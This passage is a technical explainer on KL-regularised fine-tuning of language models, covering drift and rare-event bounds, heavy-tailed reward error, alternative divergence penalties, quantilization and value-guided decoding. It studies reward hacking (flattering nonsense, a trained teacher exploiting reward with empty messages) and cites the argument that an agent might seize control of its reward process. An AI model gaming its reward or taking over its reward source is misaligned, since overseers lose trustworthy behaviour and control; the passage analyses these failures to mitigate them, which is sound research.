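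The best-response bound can fail too. Suppose a tool call succeeds with probability 0.75. A success gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and after a failure the model may try once more. The reference model makes the call with probability e⁻¹² (about one in 163,000) at each opportunity. With β = 0.05, the optimum makes the first call with probability 0.977 and, if that fails, the second with probability 0.953.

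The reference earns the reward with probability 4.6 in a million, so ln(1/p) is 12.3 nats, but the optimum drifts by 14.4 nats. The proof of the bound relied on reweighting the reference's successful episodes, most of which needed only one call. A real policy can't make the first call succeed more often, so it must sometimes take a second rare action, which adds to the drift.

The variance bound still holds and is 50 nats here. Repeating the differentiation gives the same integral, but with only the part of the reward's variance that comes from the model's own choices. That part is no larger than the total variance, which is at most R²/4.

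*Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025) studies a more general problem, with separate penalties for changing the policy and for changing the environment's transitions. If both penalty weights equal β, the solution is the exact posterior. All four bounds hold for this posterior, but no model can implement it. As the weight on changing the transitions goes to infinity, the solution approaches the soft-optimal policy.

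A weaker ratio bound still holds for that policy. Between consecutive outside replies, the log-ratios of the model's tokens sum to the difference between two values, divided by β, and both values lie between 0 and R. With k outside replies, an episode's probability ratio is therefore at most exp((k + 1)R/β). For an agent that makes 50 calls to unpredictable tools with R = 1 and β = 0.1, this bound is e⁵¹⁰, which is too large to be useful, but the expected drift is still at most 10 nats.

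## What limited drift says about behaviour

A limit on drift does not directly determine how often a model will do something harmful. To estimate that, a developer needs a bound on the probability of the harmful event, and some knowledge of which events the reward favours and which the reference policy makes possible.

### How likely a rare event can become

Let A be any set of responses, for example all those that contain dangerous instructions, and suppose that the policy drifts by at most K nats. Write p = π(A) and q = π_ref(A). Sorting responses into "in A" and "not in A" discards information, which never increases a KL divergence, so

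p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ) ≤ K

The left side equals p ln(1/q) + (1 − p) ln(1/(1 − q)) minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. That entropy is at most ln 2, and the middle term is never negative. Dropping the middle term gives the rare-event bound:

π(A) ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/π_ref(A))

With K = 5 and a one-in-a-million event, the bound is 5.69/13.8 = 0.41. A policy can nearly reach this bound by raising the event's probability to 0.411 and leaving all other proportions unchanged. The table shows the bound for other values of K, next to the limit from Pinsker's inequality and the true maximum. The last column applies to the exact optimum for a reward with R/β = K. That policy's probability ratio to the reference cannot exceed exp(R/β).

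| K, nats | Pinsker's limit | Rare-event bound | True maximum | Limit for the exact optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.057 | 0.012 | 0.0000011 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.095 | 0.0000027 |
| 5 | none | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.00015 |
| 10 | none | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.022 |

In the third row, the exact optimum writes something from A at most 0.015% of the time, while another policy with the same KL limit could do so 41% of the time. KL grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a policy can make one rare behaviour far more likely without exceeding the limit. The ratio bound prevents the exact optimum from doing this.

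A 5-nat cap on KL alone guarantees that an event stays below 1% only if its reference probability is below about 10⁻²²⁰. For the exact optimum with R/β = 5, a reference probability of 1 in 15,000 is low enough. The KL-based rare-event bound is still useful for trained networks, because it requires only a measured KL and no assumptions about how training went.

The measured KL is usually an average over prompts, which weakens the bound further. A policy that copies the reference on 99% of prompts and drifts by 500 nats on the rest has an average drift of 5 nats, but the bound rules out almost no behaviour on the remaining 1%.

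### When the reward is wrong

Whether an optimiser will make a rare event more likely depends on how the reward scores it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) expresses the training reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of a response and X is an error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

Their results depend on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. For any heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, they prove that for every target average reward and every positive KL limit, some policy reaches the target while staying within the limit.

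Take a Pareto distribution in which a reference response scores above t with probability t⁻², for t of at least 1. The average score is 2. Scores above 10,000 have probability 10⁻⁸ and average 20,000. Now raise the probability of these scores to 0.001 and keep all other proportions. The drift is

0.001 ln(0.001/10⁻⁸) + 0.999 ln 0.999 ≈ 0.0105 nats

and the average reward rises from 2 to about 22. Moving the threshold to a million and raising that event to a probability of 0.0001 adds 200 to the average reward for only 0.0017 nats. In general, raising the scores above t to a total probability of c/t adds at least about c to the average. It costs at most about (c/t) ln(1/P(score > t)) nats, which tends to zero because the logarithm grows more slowly than t.

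The result also applies to language models, because one can reweight whole responses by their scores and then calculate the token probabilities from the reweighted distribution. The forum version of the paper, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, adds that J has no maximum in this case. In the notation used here, Z is infinite and π* does not exist.

If the true utility is light-tailed under the reference, a small KL also keeps average utility close to the reference's. The policy can therefore score extremely well but be no more useful than before. In the first Pareto example, 999 of every 1,000 responses still look like the reference's, so a person reading samples probably wouldn't notice a change.

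A commenter on the forum version objected that developers could spot the extreme scores as outliers, because training would have to encounter them. The reply conceded that detection was possible but difficult, and expressed more concern about future training methods whose rewards people cannot inspect. The paper also accepts that these low-drift policies are only one family of high-scoring policies. Training might instead raise reward and drift together, which could allow utility to grow.

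Light-tailed errors are much less harmful if they are independent of utility. In that case exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β), and the second factor averages to a constant that cancels when we compute the average utility of π*. As long as Z is finite, π* has the same average utility as it would with V as the reward, and the error only adds drift. If V and X both follow a standard normal distribution and β = 1, average utility rises by 1 and the drift is 1 nat. Using V as the reward would produce the same rise with only half a nat of drift. Kwa and colleagues prove that if V also has no upper limit, the average utility of π* grows without bound as β falls to zero.

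The result depends heavily on the independence assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which utility V is standard normal and the error averages zero at every level of utility. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero elsewhere. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors, so the utility of π* stays at or below about 1 however weak the penalty is. They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why earlier experiments found that true quality fell at high drift even though reward models appear to be light-tailed.

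Their own measurements covered two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Rewards were approximately normally distributed for the chat model's texts and for the random tokens scored by the smaller model. It was unclear whether Starling's rewards for random tokens followed the same pattern.

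Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling overrates. The highest-scoring sequence they found had a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model, and its log-probability under the chat model was −1,340. Writing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence but only about 0.02 to the average reward. An optimiser would gain very little reward for that much divergence, so these reward models show no sign of the catastrophic case. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

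### What a bounded reward fixes

Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case, because a large gain in average reward then requires a minimum amount of drift. They also warn that bounding the reward can introduce its own error. For example, if a stock-trading agent is rewarded for profits clipped to a fixed interval, it receives the same reward for an enormous loss as for a loss at the interval's lower limit.

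Even when the reward stays between 0 and 1, a small drift can reduce the true utility by an arbitrary amount if that utility has a heavy lower tail. According to a reply to the forum version, limiting KL places essentially no restriction on the average of any heavy-tailed quantity.

A bounded reward also doesn't prevent ordinary over-optimisation. Suppose that half of the reference's responses are good, with utility 1 and reward 0.5. Nearly all the rest are useless and get reward 0. One response in 10,000 is flattering nonsense, with utility 0 but reward 1. Reward and utility have a correlation of 0.999 under the reference, so the reward looks excellent in testing.

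| Policy | Flattering nonsense | Average utility | Drift, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0 |
| π*, β = 0.2 | 0.2% | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| π*, β = 0.1 | 2.9% | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| π*, β = 0.05 | 81% | 0.19 | 7.16 |

Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 turns a very good policy into one that is worse than the reference. The ratio bound holds at both values, but at β = 0.05 it allows a ratio as large as e²⁰, about 485 million. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the same mechanism by splitting the reward into true acceptability and a spurious part. The exponential in π* amplifies both parts, and the paper gives a two-response example where training lowers true acceptability even though the reward had looked predictive.

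### When the reference only imitates

All of these limits apply to the policy's drift from the reference, which developers often trust because it imitates people. But a small drift from an imitator does not imply a small drift from the people it imitates, because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024, *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*).

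Training a model to predict human text minimises the KL of the human distribution from the model, which only lightly penalises the model for giving a small probability to actions people never take. Suppose a trusted person never deletes a certain file, but a model that imitates this person deletes it 1% of the time. The KL of the person from the model is ln(1/0.99), or only about 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the model has zero drift, but its KL from the person is infinite because it sometimes deletes the file and the person never does.

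Cohen and colleagues prove that even an ideal imitator has this weakness. Their imitator, ξ, uses Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor. It mixes all computable predictors, giving each a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of its program in bits, and then updates on the actions of trusted people by Bayes' rule. An agent then continues from there, with a KL penalty calculated over its whole remaining lifetime under the worst-case observations.

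The theorem concerns an event E that has never happened before and now occurs. Let U be the agent's utility function, h the history so far, and v any value below the highest that ξ predicts the agent could attain. Write ℓ for the length of the shortest program that computes something. Then there is a policy π whose predicted value exceeds v and whose KL from ξ is at most about

ℓ(U) + ℓ(E) + ℓ(v · ξ(h)) + d bits

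where d is a constant and one bit is 0.69 nats. The third term is the length of a program for a single number, the product of v and the probability that ξ gave to the history. The bound depends neither on how long the agent acts nor on how safely the trusted people behaved.

The proof modifies any predictor in the mixture so that it behaves as before until E occurs, then searches for a high-value policy and follows it. The extra code is roughly Δ bits long, where Δ is the number of bits in the bound, so the modified version starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. Until E occurs, both versions predict the data equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged. When E does occur, ξ gives a share of about 2^(−Δ) to the high-value policy, so switching to that policy adds at most about Δ bits of KL divergence from ξ.

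More data helps very little. It can only rule out events that have already happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The argument is worrying only if near-maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that an agent might get the highest reward by taking control of the process that provides it. They describe d as small, since it covers a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements, but don't give a number. If the four terms came to 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes of code, the bound would be 693 nats. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a cap of 10 nats on a single response is unsafe. But an agent that drifts by 0.01 nats per token would reach that bound in about 69,000 tokens.

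Solomonoff induction is also uncomputable, so Cohen and colleagues tested whether a real language model has a similar weakness. They used Mixtral 8x7B, trained only to predict text, as both the reference model and the student in a conversation with a teacher. They trained the teacher by reinforcement learning. A separate model scored the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and the conversation ended at 256 tokens. They designed the teacher's network so that its total drift could not exceed a fixed budget. Three runs had a budget of 20 nats and four had a budget of 10, but the researchers discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

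The trained teachers learned to send empty messages. The student tended to send empty replies back, which counted as neutral and scored 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns. After several empty messages, the reference model also predicted more of them, so continuing added little divergence. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty messages were at least as frequent, even though the drift per token was lower.

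When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred the untrained model's teaching to that of the 10-nat teachers 84.7% of the time, and to that of the 20-nat teachers 88.7% of the time. If a 10-nat policy always does something, the reference model must do it at least once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that so many real teachers would respond to their students with repeated silence, and conclude that the policy had probably drifted further from people than from the reference model.

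This supports the claim that a model trained to predict text gives too much probability to simple, repetitive behaviour, and that an optimiser can exploit this with little KL divergence from the reference model. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not test whether near-optimal policies are simple in general. The poor reward function also contributed to the behaviour by rewarding silence.

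One proposal is a more cautious reference, which keeps a set of the most plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. If one model predicts that the person replies 90% of the time and deletes a file 10% of the time, and another predicts that the person always replies, the cautious reference replies with probability 0.9, never deletes the file, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.1.

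If the set contains the true model μ, no action is more likely under the cautious reference than under μ. A policy's KL from μ is then no larger than its KL from the cautious reference, so any upper limit on KL from the cautious reference also holds for μ. If the set is wide enough, the true model stays in it with high probability, and requests for help become rarer over time. But nobody knows how to compute this reference for a large model, and Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They add that staying close to human behaviour may also limit how far such a system can surpass people.

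*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model to give lower scores where it might be wrong, rather than relying on a KL penalty to keep the policy near the reference. In its experiments, policies trained on this pessimistic reward did better without a KL penalty than with one, while policies trained on the ordinary reward still needed the penalty.

### Penalising large ratios more heavily

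Even if a KL limit permits too much, replacing it with a limit on total variation would be worse. A total variation cap of 0.01 lets the probability of any event rise by up to 0.01, including events that are impossible under the reference model, which a finite KL would keep impossible. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a cap, only actions that maximise expected reward become more likely, and these are the actions to worry about if the reward is wrong.

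Rényi divergences are stricter than KL. For an order α greater than 1,

D_α(π‖π_ref) = (1/(α − 1)) ln Σ_y π(y) ( π(y)/π_ref(y) )^(α−1)

As α approaches 1 this becomes KL, and as α grows without limit it becomes the logarithm of the maximum probability ratio. It never decreases as α increases. Sorting responses into two groups, as in the rare-event bound, gives

π(A) ≤ ( e^D · π_ref(A) )^((α−1)/α)

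where D is the cap on D_α. With a cap of 5 nats, a one-in-a-million event can reach a probability of 0.41 under KL, 0.012 at order 2, 0.0013 at order 4 and 0.00015 in the limit of infinite order.

In the first Pareto example, the policy that drifts by 0.0105 nats in KL has an order-2 divergence of 4.6 nats. But capping the order-2 divergence is not quite enough to bound the average reward for that distribution, whose variance is infinite. By Hölder's inequality, a cap of 0.01 nats at order 3 keeps the average reward below 2.54, whereas the same cap on KL puts no limit on it.

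*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows up on *Catastrophic Goodhart* by bounding how much the average reward can rise under a Rényi cap. The bound applies to rewards whose tails fall at least as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ, and it is of order D^(1/θ) when D is large. Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, because its probability ratio never exceeds n.

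The best policy under a Rényi cap multiplies reference probabilities by (r − t)^(1/(α−1)) for rewards above a threshold t, whereas π* multiplies them by exp(r/β). At order 2, the weight grows only linearly with the reward, so a huge score has much less influence. However, the policy removes every behaviour with a reward below t by giving it zero probability, which π* never does.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on the scores of a small reward model and used a stronger reward model as the judge. They made the training reward heavy-tailed by raising the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, which leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. With a KL penalty, the judge's score rose and then collapsed as the training reward kept increasing, whereas with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10 it rose and levelled off. They saw the same pattern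 when a policy learned to produce nonsense token sequences that a reward model overrates. Some of the benefit may have come from a stronger penalty, because they used β = 1 throughout and a Rényi divergence of these orders is never smaller than the KL divergence.

*A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) shows that the equation for desirability remains linear with a Rényi control cost if the controller is also risk-sensitive, meaning that its objective depends on the variability of its total cost as well as the average. This objective is therefore different from a reward minus a Rényi penalty, and its solution isn't the truncated policy above.

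### Chi-squared divergence and the states an agent visits

The chi-squared divergence, χ² = exp(D₂) − 1, gives a guarantee about true utility. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the reward has a positive correlation ρ with true utility under the reference policy. Measure the gains in both from the reference's average, in units of their standard deviations under the reference. Then

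utility gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [ reward gain − √( (1 − ρ²) χ²(π‖π_ref) ) ]

This result comes from splitting the standardised reward into ρ times the standardised utility plus a remainder with variance 1 − ρ². The square root is the Cauchy–Schwarz bound on how far the remainder's average can move when the policy changes.

In the flattering-nonsense example, this guarantee is close to the actual change in average utility. At β = 0.1, it guarantees a rise of at least 0.462, and the actual rise is 0.465. When β falls to 0.05, χ² increases from 9 to about 6,600, and the guarantee weakens to a loss of at most 0.315, which is almost exactly the actual loss.

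The correlation ρ is hard to estimate. A developer who checked 1,000 reference responses would have a 90% chance of seeing no flattering nonsense. In such a sample the reward predicts utility perfectly, so the developer would estimate ρ as 1 and the formula would give a penalty of zero. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition of a correlated reward.

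Laidlaw and colleagues compared KL and chi-squared penalties in RLHF, training policies on a smaller reward model and using a larger one as the true reward. The reference scored 16.37, and a policy trained without a penalty scored 9.16. Policies trained with the best KL and chi-squared penalties scored 16.81 and 16.94. The difference between these two scores is smaller than the standard deviation across KL runs, 0.27, although the chi-squared runs were more consistent.

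Whether the penalty compared actions or occupancy measures mattered more in tasks with many steps. An agent's occupancy measure is the distribution of the states it visits and the actions it takes there. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy could resemble the reference at each step, giving only slightly less insulin, and still push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The policy trained with the best action-level KL penalty scored −73,400, slightly worse than the reference's −72,600. Training with a chi-squared penalty on the occupancy measure raised the score to −47,600, close to the −43,400 of a policy trained on the true reward.

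The failure comes from averaging the KL over steps, since the average can be small even when the total is large. The total KL over an episode does limit changes in the states visited, because each state is part of the episode. For single responses, the two approaches are equivalent. For agents, an occupancy penalty requires training an extra network to estimate the divergence. If the penalty uses KL, the heavy-tail problem remains, as Kwa and colleagues note.

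### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor proposed limiting the probability ratio directly with a quantilizer, which ranks the reference model's responses by reward and draws at random from the top fraction q. No response becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference model, and without ties the drift is exactly ln(1/q).

*New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains the resulting guarantee. Whatever the hidden costs of each response, a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the reference's, or 10 times if it samples from the top 10%. The developer doesn't need to know the costs, only that the reference rarely incurs them. Quantilization also gets the highest expected reward of any policy with the same guarantee, because a policy that made some response more than 1/q times as likely as the reference does would break the guarantee if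 all the cost lay in that response.

The choice of q remains difficult. In the flattering-nonsense example, drawing from the top 1% gives an average utility of 0.99, because only 1% of those responses are nonsense. Drawing from the top 0.01% gives a utility of zero. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that tightening the selection can appear to improve performance until performance suddenly collapses. The guarantee also weakens with repetition. Over ten separate decisions, each drawn from the top 10%, a sequence of choices can become ten billion times as likely as under the reference.

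*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee requires a limit on how much the reward can underestimate true performance. Without that limit, only exact imitation has a guarantee. In three simulated tasks, quantilizers trained on human demonstrations all outperformed agents that maximised the flawed reward. Compared with plain imitation, drawing from the top 1% did clearly better on a hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks.

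*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expresses doubt that limiting the amount of optimisation improves safety enough to justify the lost performance, because the limit restricts an agent's planning everywhere, including where the reward is correct.

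## Decoding with an approximate desirability function

To follow the token rule for π*, a developer needs only the reference policy's next-token probabilities and the desirability z of each possible continuation. It is therefore possible to leave the language model's weights alone, train a second network ẑ to estimate z, and apply the rule while the model writes:

π̂(token | prefix) = π_ref(token | prefix) · ẑ(prefix + token) / N(prefix)

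where N(prefix) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is called value-guided decoding. If ẑ were equal to z, π̂ would be π*, and all the limits on the drift of π* would apply. But a trained ẑ has errors, and small errors at each token can add up over a long response.

### Fitting ẑ

The usual method is regression on sampled completions. The reference policy generates many responses, and a reward function scores them. The network then learns to predict exp(r/β) from only the beginning of each response, with squared error as its loss. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of exp(r/β) over the possible endings, which is z. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, ẑ would converge to z.

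For right-or-wrong rewards, the network can instead learn p, the chance that the reference model finishes correctly. The earlier formula then converts p to ẑ for any β. But a small error in p can produce a large error in ẑ. At β = 0.1, estimating p as 0.002 when the true value is 0.001 nearly doubles ẑ, from 23 to 45.

Control engineers had already found that a close approximation of the value function can give a bad controller. Zhong (2013), in *Value Function Approximation Methods for Linearly-solvable Markov Decision Process*, tested this on an unstable spring-and-mass system whose optimal value function is known exactly. Zhong fitted a smooth surface through the correct values at 121 grid points. The surface looked close to the true function, but the controller derived from it could not bring the system to rest. A controller derived from 10,201 grid points succeeded, and 121 were enough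 when the instability was removed. The controller depends on the slope of ln z, which can be wrong even when the surface has nearly the right height everywhere. Similarly, value-guided decoding depends only on the ratios of ẑ between candidate tokens, because normalizing by N(prefix) cancels any factor they share.

None of Zhong's approximations could balance an acrobot, a two-link pendulum with a single motor, but they were useful when combined with a planner that repeatedly simulates the near future. With the approximate value function and its policy as guides, the planner had to simulate only 0.8 seconds ahead instead of 1.5.

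### Why exact z is hard to compute

Computing z exactly requires averaging over every way a response could end. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with the probability that a text of T tokens ends in the word "love". In general, computing it requires adding up the probabilities of all texts with that ending, and their number grows exponentially with T.

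No algorithm is likely to avoid this in every case. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers a reference model that writes T random binary digits. Each digit determines whether to include one number from a given list of T whole numbers, and a response is correct if the included numbers add up to a given total. A program can check this quickly, but finding a correct response is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. Anyone who could compute z would know which prefixes can still lead to a correct response, and could solve the problem one digit at a time.

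*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that if P ≠ NP, then for some efficient language model and some efficiently checkable condition, no efficient token-by-token model can write exactly the responses that meet the condition. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) credits Lin and colleagues (2021) with the related result that some next-token probabilities take more than polynomial resources to express and are NP-hard even to approximate.

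The order in which a text is written can make it difficult to produce. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives the example of texts that each state a large number and then its prime factors. A program can easily produce such texts by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. But a model that writes from left to right has to state the number first and then factor it, which is believed to be hard.

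These are worst cases, and for many ordinary rewards a modest number of samples gives a good estimate of z. But they rule out an efficient method that always works, and they imply that for some rewards no practical network can represent π*. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that in some cases, any method that scores only complete responses needs a number of reward evaluations proportional to the largest probability ratio between π* and the reference, which can be close to e^{R/β}.

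Good guidance on partial responses can remove this extra computation. Suppose the reference model generates 32 random binary digits and the only correct response is all zeros. Botta and colleagues calculate that sampling whole responses until one is correct takes 2³² · 32 digits on average (about 137 billion). With a perfect test of whether a prefix can still lead to the correct response, the average is 64 digits.

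However, such a judge cannot replace z. Suppose every string except all ones is correct. The judge then accepts a run of ones until the last digit, where it forces a zero. This makes the string of ones ending in a zero twice as likely as any other correct string, whereas π* makes all correct strings equally likely in the limit of small β.

### How errors compound

Suppose that ẑ lies between z/(1 + ε) and (1 + ε)z at every prefix. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which even this accuracy is not enough. The reference writes T letters, each a, b or c with equal probability, and a response is correct if it contains no c. π* is the reference restricted to correct responses, which is the limit of small β, so it writes a and b with probability 1/2 each. If ẑ is exact except that it is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the latest letter is an a, the decoder writes a with probability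 (1 + ε)/(2 + ε).

| ε | T | Probability of a | KL(π̂‖π*), nats | Total variation from π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.524 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.524 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.6 | 20 | 0.999 |

Every response is still correct, so the average reward would not reveal the error. But the mix of responses is wrong, and the error grows with length. The expected number of a's is too high by about εT/4, while the standard deviation of the count is only about √T/2. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the total variation distance in this example is at least of order min(ε√T, 1).

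They also prove a general upper limit of 2T ln(1 + ε) on KL(π̂‖π*), which is 191 nats for ε = 0.1 and T = 1,000. The argument behind the variance bound gives a much smaller one. At any prefix, ln(ẑ/z) can differ between tokens by at most 2 ln(1 + ε), so each token adds at most ln²(1 + ε)/2 to the divergence, and

KL(π̂‖π*) ≤ T ln²(1 + ε)/2

This is 4.5 nats in the same case. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation is at most √T ln(1 + ε)/2, so growth with the square root of T is also the worst case.

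How accurate ẑ must be depends on β. An error of 0.01 in the value β ln z changes ẑ by a factor of 1.1 if β = 0.1 and 2.7 if β = 0.01.

Rohatgi and colleagues give another example, in which the value function is right but one token late. The task is the earlier one with random 0s and 1s, in which π* writes a 1 with probability 0.73, but the reward is now the fraction of 1s and β = 1/T. The estimate ẑ for each prefix is the true z of the prefix one token shorter, which is always within a factor of 2 of the correct value. But every candidate for the next token gets the same ẑ, so guidance has no effect and the decoder samples from the reference policy. Over 1,000 tokens, the reference policy's KL divergence from π* is 120 nats, and its optimality gap is 0.12 on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

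A trained network could easily lag in this way, just as a reader may notice a wrong step in a proof only after seeing the next one.

### When errors do not compound

The exact z satisfies Todorov's linear equation, in which each desirability is the average of those one token later, but a ẑ trained by regression need not. If ẑ satisfies the equation at every prefix, it is called consistent. It is then the exact desirability function for a different reward, r̂(y) = β ln ẑ(y), and π̂ is the exact optimum for that reward. The intermediate values cancel along a response, so

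π̂(y)/π*(y) = [ẑ(y)/z(y)] · [z(start)/ẑ(start)]

This ratio lies between (1 + ε)⁻² and (1 + ε)² at any length. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the total variation distance from π* is at most √(2 ln(1 + ε)), plus any error from approximate sampling. The variance argument again gives a smaller limit: KL(π̂‖π*) is at most ln²(1 + ε)/2, or about 0.005 nats for ε = 0.1.

The drift bounds also hold when decoding with ẑ, but with the range of r̂ in place of R. If ẑ is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true desirability function, that range is at most R + 2β ln(1 + ε). With R/β = 10 and ε = 0.1, the limit on drift rises only from 10 to about 10.2 nats.

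Consistency alone does not solve the problem, because every decoder of this kind is exactly optimal for some reward. The decoder that writes too many a's is optimal for a reward that includes a bonus for each a. The consistent ẑ for that reward is not within 10% of the true z. If the two are equal at the start, then at ε = 0.1 they differ by a factor of e^46.5 on a response of 1,000 a's. Small errors at each token can therefore still produce a large error over a whole response, and a consistent ẑ that is accurate everywhere may be harder to learn.

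A language model and a fine-tuned copy of it provide a consistent ẑ, which is the probability of a prefix under the copy divided by its probability under the original. This ratio satisfies the equation exactly, with the original model as the reference. According to Rohatgi and colleagues, this may explain why value functions defined this way have guided the choice of individual tokens better in experiments than those trained by regression.

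*Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2024) used such ratios from small models to steer larger ones. Guidance from a 7-billion-parameter pair raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as scored by a judge, from 34.4% to 37.9%, although the small models won only about 10% of such comparisons. The guarantee for consistent functions does not cover this use, because the ratio is consistent only when the small untuned model is the reference.

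Zhou and colleagues also replaced sampling from the reweighted probabilities with a form of beam search, which extends several partial responses at once and keeps those with the highest scores. Rohatgi and colleagues show that ordinary beam search can fail even with the exact z. In their example, half of all responses earn a safe reward of 0.5, and a rare group earns 1. The prefixes of the safe group have the higher z for the first half of the response, so beam search discards the others and always earns 0.5. Sampling from π* earns about 0.67 on average. For 40-token responses, beam search would have to keep more than 500,000 partial responses to avoid this mistake.

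### Sampling with backtracking

Ordinary decoding never removes a token, so it cannot use later information to correct earlier tokens. Botta and colleagues' simple remedy was to delete the last few tokens when a trained verifier rejected a prefix, then regenerate them using the reference model's most likely token at each step. This improved accuracy and efficiency, but they had to choose by hand how many tokens to delete and how often.

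Rohatgi and colleagues replace these choices with a random walk called VGB, which adapts Sinclair and Jerrum's 1989 method for sampling solutions to combinatorial problems. The walk moves through the tree of all prefixes as follows.

1. Start with an empty response.
2. Give each possible next token the weight π_ref(token | prefix) · ẑ(prefix + token), as in ordinary guided decoding.
3. Give the option of deleting the last token the weight ẑ(prefix). An empty response has nothing to delete, and at a complete response deletion is the only option.
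4. With probability one half, stay put. Otherwise, choose one of the options with probability proportional to its weight.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times. If the walk ends at a complete response, return it, and otherwise start again.

For complete responses, ẑ is exactly exp(r/β), so decoding requires access to the reward. The two-letter tree from the earlier section, where only "ab" earned a reward, shows why the method works. Suppose ẑ lags by one letter, so it gives both "a" and "b" the value 2.60 instead of their true values, 4.19 and 1. Ordinary guided decoding then picks "a" or "b" as the first letter with equal probability. The walk is also equally likely to go to either letter first, but when it moves from "b", it goes back 72% of the time, compared with 38% from "a", because the continuations of "b" have lower weights.

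| Response | Ordinary guided decoding | Walk stopped at first complete response | Long walk, and π* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| aa | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| ba | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| bb | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

The last column is exact for any positive ẑ. Each link in the tree joins a prefix to the same prefix with one more token. If we multiply the weights at each prefix by that prefix's total probability under the reference, every link has the same weight in both directions, π_ref(longer prefix) · ẑ(longer prefix). A walk with this symmetry visits each point, in the long run, in proportion to the total weight of its links. A complete response has only one link, with weight π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), which is proportional to π*(y). Errors in ẑ at partial responses change how much time the walk spends at them, but not the proportions among complete responses.

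The errors do affect how quickly the walk converges. If ẑ is within a factor of 1 + ε of z everywhere, about T²(1 + ε)⁴ ln(1/δ) steps are enough, up to constants and further logarithmic factors. The walk then ends at a complete response with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)T), and the distribution of these responses is within total variation distance δ of π*. A corollary bounds the optimality gap by βδ, so the KL divergence from π* is at most δ nats and the drift is at most R/β + δ.

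Each run succeeds with probability of order 1/T, so generating one response takes about T³ steps. Making the walk stay longer at complete responses reduces this to about T². For 1,000 tokens, that is still on the order of a million steps, compared with 1,000 for ordinary decoding. A developer can shorten the walk by treating blocks of tokens as single moves, but each move then takes more computation to sample.

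### Average errors

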